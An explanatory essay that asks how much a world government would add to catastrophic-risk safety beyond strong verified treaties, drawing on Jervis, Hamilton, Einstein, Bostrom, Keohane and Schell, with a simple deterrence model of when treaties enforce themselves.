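# How Much Safety Would World Government Add to Strong Treaties?

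## What is being compared

A world government would be one common political authority over all humankind. None has ever existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from Dante, who argued for a universal emperor in the early fourteenth century, to Albert Einstein, who in 1946 wanted a world government with "sole disposition of offensive weapons". Serious discussion had largely died out by the 1950s, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would trust such a body. Scholars took the idea up again after the Cold War.

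Safety is one of the main reasons people give for wanting a world government. States that compete may build weapons that all of them would rather live without, and may neglect a danger that threatens them all. Coordination risk is the part of catastrophic risk that exists because independent states compete or fail to act together, and it arises with nuclear weapons, biological weapons and advanced AI. The world might be much safer under a single government over all states, or under treaties strong enough to hold states to their promises while leaving them sovereign. It is harder to say how much safety the government would add if the treaties were already in place.

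### Anarchy

In the study of international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states. It does not mean chaos, since states share laws, customs and courts, and mostly find it convenient to respect them. But when a powerful state does not, the others have no higher authority to turn to. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that where no institution can make and enforce international law, a policy that brings benefits if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not.

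Jervis used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain the problem. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like to share the stag, then to catch a rabbit while the others wait, then for everyone to chase rabbits, and last to wait alone. States likewise rank general disarmament first, then being armed while the others are disarmed, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed while the others are armed. They all prefer disarmament to an arms race, but they may get the arms race anyway, because a state that doubts the others has reason to arm, and saying so gives the others reason to arm too.

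Real states face further problems. A government cannot bind its successors. A country that depends on foreign supplies may try to seize the land they come from, since nobody can guarantee access. Jervis counted this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain correctly saw it as a weapon aimed at itself, though the British often forgot that the Royal Navy already threatened German colonies and trade.

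A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, illustrates the reasoning with a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and a good deal of money would have been spent. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side might build.

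Arms races have causes other than suspicion. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. When one state pays for arms to deter the other, peace becomes less valuable to it and attack more attractive by comparison. The other state then needs more arms to deter it, and the cycle repeats. On this account, proof of everyone's peaceful intentions would not be enough to end the wasteful spending on arms.

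War is a puzzle because it harms both sides, so there ought to be a bargain that both prefer. Patel (1999), summarising an earlier article by Fearon, gives two reasons why rational leaders can miss that bargain. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to uphold a deal once they have made it. Inspectors can help reveal hidden strength, but they do much less to make a state keep a promise that it will have good reason to break in ten years. The case for a common government is most obvious for promises of this kind.

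Neglect of common dangers has a different cause. If every state would gain from removing a harm, but only the state that acts bears the burden, each has reason to wait for another to act. Political scientists call this the collective action problem, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* applies it to climate change, terrorism and humanitarian intervention.

Anarchy is more dangerous when a state loses more from others' cheating. Jervis asked why, given so gloomy a picture, "are we not all dead?" Part of his answer was that states are harder to destroy than people. A state that can survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement can wait and see what others do. Technology can take away that ability to survive without changing who governs whom. Waltz, a leading theorist of anarchy, made much the same distinction when he argued that nuclear weapons changed how states provide for their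 security but not the fact that each must look after itself.

### Five arrangements

Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from cooperating, gain less from cheating, or have better reason to expect the other side to cooperate. He added that a state would gladly give up its own power to cheat if all the others lost theirs. Treaties mostly change incentives and expectations, while a government takes away the power to cheat. Several arrangements lie between a bare promise and a world state, and five are enough for most purposes.

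An unverified treaty is the weakest of the arrangements compared here. A state that signs one gives up the legal right to do something, such as keep a certain weapon, but keeps the means to do it. Other states must rely on their own intelligence services to find out whether it complies. Hobbes, who saw no pressing need for a government over governments, thought leagues between states were lawful and useful "for the time they last", and the same can fairly be said of unverified treaties.

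Under a verified treaty with penalties, states also let inspectors into places they would rather keep closed, and agree in advance that they will lose trade, money or something worse if they violate it. They keep their armies and usually a legal right to withdraw. If a state refuses to accept a penalty, only other states can enforce it. A strong treaty regime is the most demanding version of this arrangement, with intrusive verification, agreed penalties and near-universal membership.

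A limited authority is an international body with binding power over one dangerous technology and no general power to govern. States give up the final decision only in that field. The body might license or close a laboratory over the host government's objection. The philosopher Thomas Pogge defends a broader scheme of this type, in which world bodies have ultimate authority on some matters and states on others. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pogge rejects "all-or-nothing debates about world government".

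In a federation, the members give up the right to make war, the final say in their disputes with each other and, usually, the right to leave. They keep their own laws on most other matters. After 1945 the United World Federalists wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments and courts that could enforce their judgments. Scholars disagree about how much states would have to give up. The legal scholar Richard Falk, who does not favour world government, counts general and complete disarmament of states among its minimum features. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), by the political theorist Alexander Wendt, requires less. It defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but allows a world state to leave national armies in place if a common structure can command them against a threat. Members must still give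 up sovereignty over security. Wendt classes states that promise to defend one another but keep that sovereignty as a collective security system, not a world state.

A unitary world state would give the central government all the remaining powers. It could lend some to regions and take them back. Few modern advocates of world government want this. It also seems to add less to safety than the earlier steps, since many of the extra powers concern schools, taxes and local affairs, which have little to do with who can start a war. Federations and unitary states both count as unification, which means placing all states under one government with final legal authority and control of major armed force.

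Real institutions do not always fit this order. The European Union makes binding law on many subjects. Wendt thought it was close to meeting the requirements of a regional state, and held that a "completed" version covering the globe would be a world state. But on the powers that bear most directly on war, the Union was closer to a treaty than to a federation. Its members made their own decisions on defence, and as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out, the Union had no power to stop Britain from joining the war in Iraq. Britain later left the Union lawfully.

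### Singletons, and why names mislead

Discussions of catastrophic risk often use the term "singleton", which is broader than "world government". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

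A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to challenge. It could also be a moral code. Bostrom imagines a code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. If enough agents adopt it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, the remaining agents may find it in their own interest to join. If the code became universal and prescribed enough to coordinate the actions of the whole world society, it would be a singleton with no government in the ordinary sense. Bostrom holds that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

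Like the code Bostrom describes, a treaty system might well qualify as a singleton if its members traded with one another on better terms than with outsiders, inspectors monitored compliance, states were worse off staying out, and the rules were detailed enough to direct what states do. Most conceivable treaties would not qualify. A regime that a great power can leave at will has not secured its own existence, and an arms agreement does not raise taxes or draw borders. But the definition does not sharply separate treaties from singletons, so showing that only a singleton can end arms races would not by itself show that the world needs a government.

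Asking who holds the powers that affect the risk of catastrophe is more useful than going by a proposal's name, and this applies to older proposals too. Kant's "pacific federation" belongs with the treaties, because it had no power like a state's and left its members free. Einstein's "world government" would have settled disputes by judicial decision and held the offensive weapons, but it might have left nearly everything else to nations.

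| Arrangement | Who detects a violation | Who rules on it | Who acts against it | Can a state lawfully leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified treaty | Each state, by its own means | Each state for itself | Each state for itself | Usually |
| Verified treaty with penalties | Inspectors and other parties | The parties, or a body they set up | Other parties | Usually |
| Limited authority | The authority's inspectors | The authority, in its own field | The authority, or states at its request | Depends on the charter |
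| Federation | Federal agencies | Federal courts | Federal forces, or members' forces under federal command | As a rule, no |
| Unitary world state | Central agencies | Central courts | Central forces | No |

Bostrom's later work also supports asking what powers an institution has. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which concerns inventions that could devastate civilisation by default, he wants institutions that can resolve the highest-stakes disputes between states, but says they need not be able to make states cooperate on many other issues.

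### Measuring the difference

Three probabilities are enough to state the question exactly. Each is the chance of a global catastrophe over the same fixed period, such as a century. Each is a single figure for the whole period, so it doesn't show how the risk changes during that time.

- R0 is the risk under today's order.
- RT is the risk under a strong treaty regime.
- RU is the risk under unification.

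The captured share is the fraction of the safety gain from unification that the treaty regime would also deliver:

captured share = (R0 − RT) / (R0 − RU)

The marginal gain is the further reduction in risk from moving from the treaty regime to unification:

marginal gain = RT − RU

In an invented example, R0 is 10%, RT is 4% and RU is 3%. The treaties remove six percentage points of risk and unification removes seven. The captured share is 6/7, or about 86%, and the marginal gain is one percentage point.

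People can easily quote whichever figure suits their side. A share of 86% makes the treaties sound nearly sufficient, but if the catastrophe killed everyone, a marginal gain of one percentage point would save about 80 million lives in expectation at today's population. The share also doesn't show how large the risks are. If all three risks were ten times smaller, the share would still be 86%, but the marginal gain would fall to a tenth of a percentage point. If unification were more dangerous than the treaties but still safer than today's order, the marginal gain would be negative and the share would exceed 100%. If unification were no safer than today's order, the share would be meaningless because there would be no total gain to measure it against.

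All three figures must cover total risk, not just coordination risk. Unification abolishes independent states, so it removes coordination risk almost by definition, and counting only that risk would decide the comparison in unification's favor from the start. But a world government could cause catastrophes of its own. Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". Dangers that would be the same under every arrangement, such as an asteroid that no government could deflect, add equally to each figure, so they don't affect the differences between them.

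The formulas give a fair comparison only if world government and treaties are idealized to the same degree. Dante's emperor already possesses everything, so he desires nothing more and keeps the peace among kings who are as greedy as real ones were. This compares an ideal government with actual states. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, tended to do the opposite. In passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he expects a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife, but entrusts considerable powers to bodies such as the United Nations "ideally conceived".

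A fair comparison assumes the same competence, honesty and political will on both sides. A world with enough trust to form a federation would also have enough trust to write better treaties than any now in force. Likewise, anyone who assumes that treaty inspectors can enter every site and that violations are always punished should assume that a world government's officials are just as diligent. The transition to each arrangement should be treated the same way. Rousseau feared that founding a federation of Europe might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages. If RU includes that kind of harm, RT should include the harm done by pressing reluctant states into a strong treaty regime.

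The useful comparison is between imperfect treaties and an imperfect world government. If every state kept every promise, a treaty could forbid whatever a government could, and a world government would add almost no safety. The two options differ when people cheat, make mistakes or change their minds. Governments are imperfect too. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* concedes, on behalf of world government's advocates, that even the most effective national governments have not eradicated crime.

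## The case that only a common government is reliable

Most people who think only a common government can keep the world safe accept that treaties help. They object that a treaty is weakest when a state has the most to gain by breaking it, which is also when other states most need it to hold. They argue that a common government would be reliable even then.

### Punishing states and punishing people

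Alexander Hamilton made an early version of this argument about the thirteen American states. In December 1787, in *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, the fifteenth of the Federalist Papers, he tried to persuade New Yorkers to adopt the proposed United States Constitution. Under the Confederation, Congress could ask the states for soldiers and money but had no power to raise either from citizens. Its resolutions were laws in theory, but in practice the states obeyed or ignored them as they liked. Hamilton complained that a foreign power still held American posts it had promised by treaty to give up. The Americans could not protest with dignity, because they had broken the same treaty.

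Hamilton blamed all this on one design mistake, that Congress made laws for states instead of for people. A law without a penalty is only advice, and Hamilton saw two ways to impose a penalty, through the courts or by military force. Courts can punish individuals, but they can't force a state to obey. A union that gives orders only to states must therefore send an army against any that disobey, so every breach of the law "must involve a state of war". A government avoids this by making its laws for individuals, so that if an official or a merchant breaks one, the courts can punish that person while the rest of the state carries on.

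Hamilton described such a war in *Federalist 16*, dated three days later. The accused state would look for allies among its neighbours. If it found none, it could turn to foreign powers, which would usually be willing to help divide a union they feared. Wounded pride would drive the state to extremes, and the first war of this kind would probably end the union.

In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a European peace plan that relied on the method Hamilton rejected. Europe's princes would form a permanent alliance, with a congress to settle their disputes. If any member defied the congress, all the others would attack it and share the cost, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The threat might well have made a small principality comply, but carrying it out against France would have meant the kind of general war that the alliance was supposed to prevent.

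Hamilton also explained why members would disobey: people behave worse in groups because each carries only part of the blame, rulers resent outside control, and each state judges a common measure by its own immediate interests, without knowing much about the situation of the whole. Disobedience also spreads. Some American states fell further behind in their contributions than others, and those that had paid more began to ask why they should carry more than their share. One after another, they withdrew their support. This applies directly to arms treaties, where one unpunished violation gives every other party a reason to reconsider.

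Hamilton thought a league could work for specific purposes if the treaty fixed the details of time, place and quantity and left nothing to later discretion. But it would depend on its members' good faith, and he recalled that early in the eighteenth century the states of Europe had formed triple and quadruple alliances and broken them almost at once.

Members of a strong treaty regime would not have to rely on good faith alone. They could, for example, cut off a violator's trade, a kind of penalty that Hamilton's two forms of coercion, court judgments and war, leave out. Such penalties can be enough when a violation brings modest gains. They are much less likely to stop a state that expects a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that it need not fear punishment by others. If the penalties fail, the other states must accept the violation or fight, as Hamilton said.

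Punishing individuals keeps the peace only if their own government allows it or is too weak to stop it. A world court could order the arrest of a weapons scientist in a nuclear-armed country, but if that country's government protected the scientist, the court would need an army to enforce the order.

### Rearming in a crisis

The atomic bomb turned this old argument into a political campaign. In October 1945 Einstein joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the novelist Thomas Mann and others in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", as Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* recounts. Einstein believed that sovereign nations with great power would sooner or later go to war, and that atomic energy had made this existing problem more urgent. Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that he wanted to entrust the secret of the bomb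 to a world government and opposed giving it to the United Nations or the Soviet Union.

These campaigners would not have been satisfied with a ban on atomic weapons. Disarmament destroys weapons but leaves the knowledge of how to make them, most of the industry, and governments that can order production to resume. A government may have little reason to give that order in peacetime, but in a crisis it may fear that its rival has already done so and that whoever builds the weapons first will win.

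Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made the argument in a joint manifesto, which Russell presented to the press in London on 9 July 1955. They wrote that peacetime promises not to use hydrogen bombs would no longer bind anyone once war began, and that both sides would then start making the bombs. They still favoured an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, because it could reduce tension and the fear of sudden attack, but they denied that it would be a final solution. In 1947 the two had disagreed about the roles of the United States and the Soviet Union and the immediate steps toward peace, according to Blitz's *Non-Absolute Pacifism*.

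The danger depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to go from starting a forbidden activity to gaining a usable advantage. If inspectors notice within a month, other states have time to respond when making a bomb takes two years, but they may have none when making the bomb takes three weeks. The argument about rearmament is therefore much stronger for technologies with short breakout times.

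To take away nations' means of rearming, Einstein (1947) proposed in *Atomic War or Peace* that they pool all their military forces and keep only local police. The common government would mix these forces and spread them across the world. Einstein modeled this on the Austro-Hungarian Empire, which avoided stationing regiments only in their home provinces, where local loyalties might influence them. No member could secede. Once the United Nations had its own forces, it would hold atomic bombs to deter an atomic attack by an aggressor or a rebellious nation, but would never use them first. A national government that wanted to rearm would have to start with only its police, while foreign troops were stationed on its soil.

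Einstein would have left nearly everything outside the military field to the member nations, though he suspected the common government might also need some authority over economic matters, because economic upsets can lead to war. Members would not have to be full democracies, as long as they let their people elect the representatives by secret ballot.

Einstein later put less weight on institutions, writing in *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950) that peaceful cooperation rests first on mutual trust and only second on courts and police. He warned against expecting too much from international control, citing the experience of Prohibition in the United States. Advocates of treaties could say the same about their inspectors, but the admission is more awkward for an advocate of world government. If cooperation depends mostly on trust, a world government would be reliable for much the same reason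 as a good treaty, and would fail in much the same circumstances.

### When striking first pays

Einstein and Russell worried mostly about weapons that already existed, while Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about inventions still to come. It holds that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing great harm, the world cannot reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

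The part of his argument that bears most on war is a thought experiment called "safe first strike". It starts from the actual Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack and hit back, most importantly those on submarines, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more toward a pre-emptive strike in a crisis.

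Bostrom then imagines different technology. Suppose submarines were easy to track, and one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area. Suppose too that missile launches were so hard to detect that nobody could fire back before the missiles landed. The side that struck first would survive fairly well and destroy the other. Mutual fear would be enough to start a war that neither government wanted. If conquest also brought large economic gains, the temptation to strike would be even greater.

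Parts of this resemble real events. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that the United States could once identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. He also notes that better sensors, drones and AI now threaten the ability of small nuclear arsenals to survive an attack. Biological weapons, swarms of killer drones or AI itself might create a similar incentive to strike first. Races to build AI can create a related pressure even if nobody plans an attack, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take more risk.

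A treaty faces about its worst case when a state can strike first without fear of retaliation. If one state disarms and another hides a few missiles, the honest state may not survive. Its risk is greater than that of the hunter in the stag hunt, who only went hungry if he waited alone at his post.

Bostrom holds that with effective global governance "the solution becomes trivial". The governing institution would forbid all states from using the technology destructively. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons, conduct inspections as intrusive as necessary, and keep an arsenal of its own in case anyone tried to break out.

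The word "trivial" can mislead, because Bostrom defines strong global governance as the ability to secure cooperation even where states have very strong incentives to break an agreement or never sign it. Anyone with that ability would find the problem easy. A strong treaty would also require dismantling and inspection, but it may lack the power to make an unwilling state comply. The definition does not show whether only a government could supply that power.

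Bostrom's evidence that states will not manage without such a power comes from the Cold War. Both sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet after decades of effort the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks it would be risky to count on states trying harder if the danger were worse. A more dangerous technology might also give states more to gain from cheating on a treaty or staying out of it. He does mention one clear success, the Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion.

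Treaties may also take too long to make. States that wait for a danger to appear before cooperating must explain why they need an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions to carry them out. Domestic opposition, or a few governments holding out for better terms, can delay this for decades. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Yet the warning could be short, or even come too late if people deny the danger or if explaining it would teach others how to cause it.

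This is a good argument for building institutions before a crisis, but a weaker one for a world government, because a treaty organisation can also be set up in advance. Bostrom accepts "unilateral hegemonic strength or powerful multilateral institutions". His hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even if the other countries remained legally sovereign. A world state is therefore only one way to provide the capacity his argument requires. He also acknowledges that he has almost nothing to say about the downsides of such power, so the argument covers only coordination risk.

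### The state that changes its mind

Wendt argues that collective security would be unstable even if every state wanted peace and had promised to defend the others. A revolution might bring an aggressive government to power in one member. Because the members have kept their sovereignty, the others would have no right to stop that state from leaving and arming for an attack. Kant hoped that states would disarm voluntarily, but a state that has disarmed can rearm. The problem is worst with the strongest states, and Wendt thinks that any order short of a world state will remain unstable as long as great powers can use force without answering to anyone.

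Wendt also takes states' insistence on a right to leave as a sign that they are not fully committed to protecting one another. If they were, he argues, they would lose nothing by making the commitment binding, so their only reason to refuse is that they want to be able to change their minds. This overlooks a legitimate reason for refusing. A state may intend to keep its promise and still fear that bad leaders will one day control the common authority. The right to leave protects that state as well as one that intends to cheat.

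Wendt argues that a world state would have the means to prevent secession, but he does not claim that force would be enough. Existing states have broken up despite using force, and he expects that an empire that denied its subjects equal standing would eventually break up too. He also points out a difficulty in Hobbes's case for a common power that keeps everyone in awe. Such a power needs soldiers and police, who are armed and could turn on one another. There is no stronger force to keep them in order, so at some point obedience has to rest on something other than fear.

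Treaties and governments differ less than they first appear to, because a treaty depends on governments choosing to comply and a world state would depend on its soldiers and officials choosing to obey. A world state may still be safer, since a general who wants to rebel must persuade many people who have sworn loyalty to the world state, while a president who wants to leave a treaty can usually just give the order. Rebelling is also harder in an army that mixes nationalities, as Einstein wanted, than in a national one.

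Wendt's best-known claim is that a world state is inevitable, probably within 100 to 200 years. He cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 states today. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon 2005) rejects the claim of inevitability. Whether a world state is inevitable has little bearing on how much safety it would add.

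### Which advantages need full sovereignty?

According to these arguments, a common government would have four advantages over treaties. It could use force against great powers, stop states from leaving, act quickly, and bind states that refuse to agree. Not all of these advantages require a government with power over everything.

Using force against great powers comes closest to requiring unification. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union were so much stronger than everyone else that no group of countries could have restrained either of them short of war. A world constitution would not have changed this if both had kept their forces. Some current proposals have the same weakness. Writing in 2019 for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a world parliament, Jo Leinen and Andreas Bummel propose a federal world republic that would make the rules on the use of force but leave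 some military and police capabilities at lower levels of government. If those capabilities included a great power's nuclear arsenal, the republic would be in much the same position as Hamilton's Congress.

To coerce a great power, a common authority would need stronger forces than any member. It would also need its own soldiers and revenue, since the US Congress was weak under the Articles of Confederation because it depended on the states for both. A body that commands the strongest army in the world and can tax people to pay for it already has most of the powers of a world government. The main alternative is for all the great powers to cut their forces so far that the rest of the world could restrain any one of them. A treaty could arrange this, but it would be safe only if rearming took a long time and others could see it happening.

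Preventing exit requires less than a common government. The drafters of a treaty can leave out the right to withdraw, and Saint-Pierre's alliance was meant to be irrevocable, but such terms do little if the departing state keeps its weapons, factories and specialists. How much it can take with it matters more. A state whose dangerous material sits in a jointly guarded store in another country would have to start again, which would give the others time to react. This requires common custody of only one technology. It works well for something rare and bulky, such as the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a bomb, but badly for a pathogen that a trained person could make with ordinary laboratory equipment. Even a world government does not prevent exit completely, and Einstein accepted that forbidding secession brought a risk of civil war.

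Acting quickly depends on being able to decide without asking every member again. States can arrange this by treaty if they let a council act by majority vote in a defined field, but it is much harder to delegate power over a danger that nobody has foreseen. A body set up to control uranium would have no authority over a new virus, while a world government with general powers would. This advantage of unification matters most if future dangers are varied and give little warning. It may be smaller in practice, because a government with the power to act quickly may not do so. Bostrom himself warns that a global institution might suffer from "bureaucratic sclerosis".

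Holdouts are most dangerous when just one is enough to allow a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines a biological invention that would let one malicious person kill billions. If one country refused to monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, every other country would be exposed. A treaty does not bind a state that refuses to sign it, and Leinen and Bummel add that the compromises needed to win signatures often weaken a treaty to what the least willing states will accept. A world government could require monitoring everywhere. An international authority over biology alone could do so too, if its members had already accepted its right to make such rules.

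A state can refuse to join a world government just as it can refuse a treaty, and it has more reason to, since it would be giving up more. After 1945 the most important holdout was the Soviet Union, which also rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Einstein wanted to found a world government without the Soviets if necessary. It would have kept no military secrets from them, let them observe every session and let them join whenever they chose. He admitted that this was very dangerous. Russell, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, once argued that the only way to get a world government was to wage war on the Soviet Union. Around 1960 the American thinkers Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but they could not say how to create one when neither superpower would agree.

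A common government therefore helps when member states object to a new rule, but it does nothing to make states join. Other countries can often put enough pressure on a small holdout without a common government. Compelling a great power with nuclear weapons would take the kind of force that a common authority could have only if the great powers had already given up their own.

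## The case that agreements among sovereign states are enough

Hamilton thought a law without a penalty is only advice. Supporters of treaties can agree and still deny that the penalty must come from a world government. A state that breaks an agreement may lose trade, allies and the chance of better agreements later, and other states can impose all of these losses. If the losses are heavy enough and come soon enough, even a selfish state will keep the agreement.

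### Cooperation without a ruler

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane made this argument from assumptions a pessimist would accept. He assumed that governments care only about their own interests, which they calculate on every issue. One theory of the time held that international cooperation depended on a dominant power. But American dominance had been fading since the 1970s, and Keohane wanted to explain why the trade and monetary institutions the United States had set up still existed.

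Keohane started from the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither cheated. If they play once, both cheat. But governments rarely deal with each other only once, and they can usually stop cooperating when they discover that a partner has stopped. He drew on Robert Axelrod's work on "tit for tat", in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This strategy does well in many situations if the players care enough about the future. The threat to retaliate is essential, since players gain by cheating someone who never retaliates.

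States are also few enough to watch one another closely and notice a failure to contribute that would be missed in a large crowd. There are only about 200 of them, a handful matter in most negotiations, and only nine have nuclear weapons. Institutions can reserve some benefits for members. A country outside the International Monetary Fund may gain when the Fund prevents a debt crisis, but it can't borrow from the Fund.

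Economists already had an argument that people can solve such problems without a government. In Keohane's version, soot from a paint factory dirties the clothes that a laundry hangs out to dry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both will gain. The economist Ronald Coase showed that bargains like this work when legal rights are clear, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane pointed out that world politics meets none of these conditions, and concluded that states need institutions to partly supply them.

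Keohane thought the most important thing institutions provide is information. A buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will offer a low price for both, so the owners of good cars don't sell. Similarly, a government that can't tell whether a partner will keep its promises may turn down an agreement that would have helped them both. An institution gives its members a standard for judging one another's behaviour and a place to share information, and its staff can give everyone the same facts. Keohane even saw an advantage in the leaks that American officials complained about, because foreigners find it easier to believe a government whose decisions they can observe. Arms inspections likewise help governments judge whether others are keeping their military promises.

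Keohane had limited faith in direct retaliation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allowed members to retaliate against a violator, but they had done so only once, and ineffectively. Retaliation costs money, so each victim would rather leave it to the others. Keohane thought reputation works better because the violator bears all the harm. He imagined a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. The government might gain by breaking the rules for them, but it would then struggle more to open foreign markets for its semiconductors. He compared this with societies without a central authority, where the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson found that the one public crime was often "being a bad character".

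The difficulty of building a replacement gives states another reason to obey an institution once it exists. Keohane therefore expected institutions to survive changes that would have prevented their founding. A strong treaty regime might likewise outlast a moderate decline in trust between the great powers, but the same difficulty means it may be very hard to start.

All this evidence comes from trade, money and oil, and in two footnotes Keohane mentioned conditions that arms agreements may not meet. Reputation restrains a government only if its actions are not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. Repeated dealing also works better when force is of little use, because no sudden violent act can end the relationship. A government that cheats on trade in nuts and bolts will have to face its partners again next year, which may not be true of one that cheats on missiles. Strong states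 can also leave when the rules become too burdensome, as the United States did in August 1971 when it broke the Bretton Woods monetary rules after following them for years. The world economy survived that, but a great power's exit from a disarmament agreement could be far more dangerous.

Keohane also warned that showing how one institution does a job does not rule out that another could do it as well or better. His theory gives good reason to think that the captured share can be high, at least where cheaters gain little, but it does not show what a government would add.

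### When a treaty enforces itself

A short calculation shows how detection, penalties and concern for the future combine. Suppose a cheater gains G a year for T years before others detect it, then loses L every year from then on, compared with complying. Governments usually care less about later years than about this one. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, expresses how much less. If d is 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90% of the same benefit now, and a benefit the year after is worth 81%.

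The total value of the gains is

G + dG + … + d^(T−1)·G = G(1 − d^T) / (1 − d)

and the total value of the losses is

d^T·L + d^(T+1)·L + … = d^T·L / (1 − d)

Compliance pays if the gains are no larger than the losses. The factor 1 − d cancels, which leaves

(1 − d^T)G ≤ d^T·L

A treaty is self-enforcing if every member does better by complying than by breaking it and facing the penalty. Other states still have to impose the penalty, but nobody has to force members to comply.

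Suppose d is 0.9 and the yearly gain from cheating is twice the later loss from the penalty, so G = 2L. The table below gives the totals in units of L.

| Years before detection | Value of the gains | Value of the losses | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 9.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.80 | 8.10 | Yes |
| 3 | 5.42 | 7.29 | Yes |
| 4 | 6.88 | 6.56 | No |
| 5 | 8.19 | 5.90 | No |

The treaty holds if other states detect the cheating within three years, but fails if they take four. Although cheating is very profitable, the treaty can hold because the penalty lasts much longer than the gains.

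Heavier penalties give inspectors more time. If the penalty were twice as large, so that G = L, the treaty would hold if inspectors found the cheating within six years. They would have less time if governments were less patient: with the original penalty and d at 0.8, they would have to find it within one year. With d at 0.5, even a year would be too long. A leader who expects to lose power or a war in the next few months may be at least that impatient, which is one reason a treaty that works in peacetime can fail in a crisis.

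Inspectors don't need to catch every violation. Suppose instead that they have the same chance p of catching the cheater at the end of each year. The condition becomes

(1 − d)G ≤ d·p·L

With d = 0.9 and G = 2L, the smallest yearly chance p that would deter a government that thinks this way is 22%.

L, the penalty for cheating, is the doubtful part, because other states must be willing to pay for the sanctions, and Keohane's remarks about GATT suggest that they often aren't. A state that expects half the promised penalty will be deterred only if it expects to be caught within two years instead of three. If it expects everyone to lift the sanctions after five years, it must expect to be caught within one. A treaty with excellent inspectors can still fail if its members are known to lift sanctions quickly.

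It also fails if cheating brings a decisive advantage. Nobody can then punish the cheater, so L and the right side of the inequality both fall to zero, and any gain makes cheating worthwhile. Neither patience nor a good reputation prevents this, because the cheater no longer needs its partners' trust.

But a weapons programme doesn't usually bring steady gains from its first day, and it may bring none until the weapon works. A cheater caught before then has spent a great deal, gained nothing and still faces the penalty. So if the others can respond within the breakout time, L is still there and fairly ordinary penalties may be enough, but if they can't, no penalty written into the treaty will help. This applies equally to a hidden missile force and to the kind of lead some people expect from advanced AI.

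### Abolishing the bomb without a world government

The American writer Jonathan Schell first supported world government and then looked for an alternative to it. His book *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) described what a nuclear war would do to the planet. Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* (1982) summed it up as an impassioned argument that nuclear weapons had made war obsolete and world government imperative. Schell did not explain how to create such a government. He wrote that the task was to "reinvent politics" and left it to others.

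Two years later, in *The Abolition*, Schell himself now sought a way to get rid of nuclear weapons without founding a world government, since the world showed "virtually no interest" in one. He wrote that no world police force would enforce the abolition agreement, and that each nation would keep it because it knew that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage". Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on British defence, quoted the passage in The New York Review of Books (1984).

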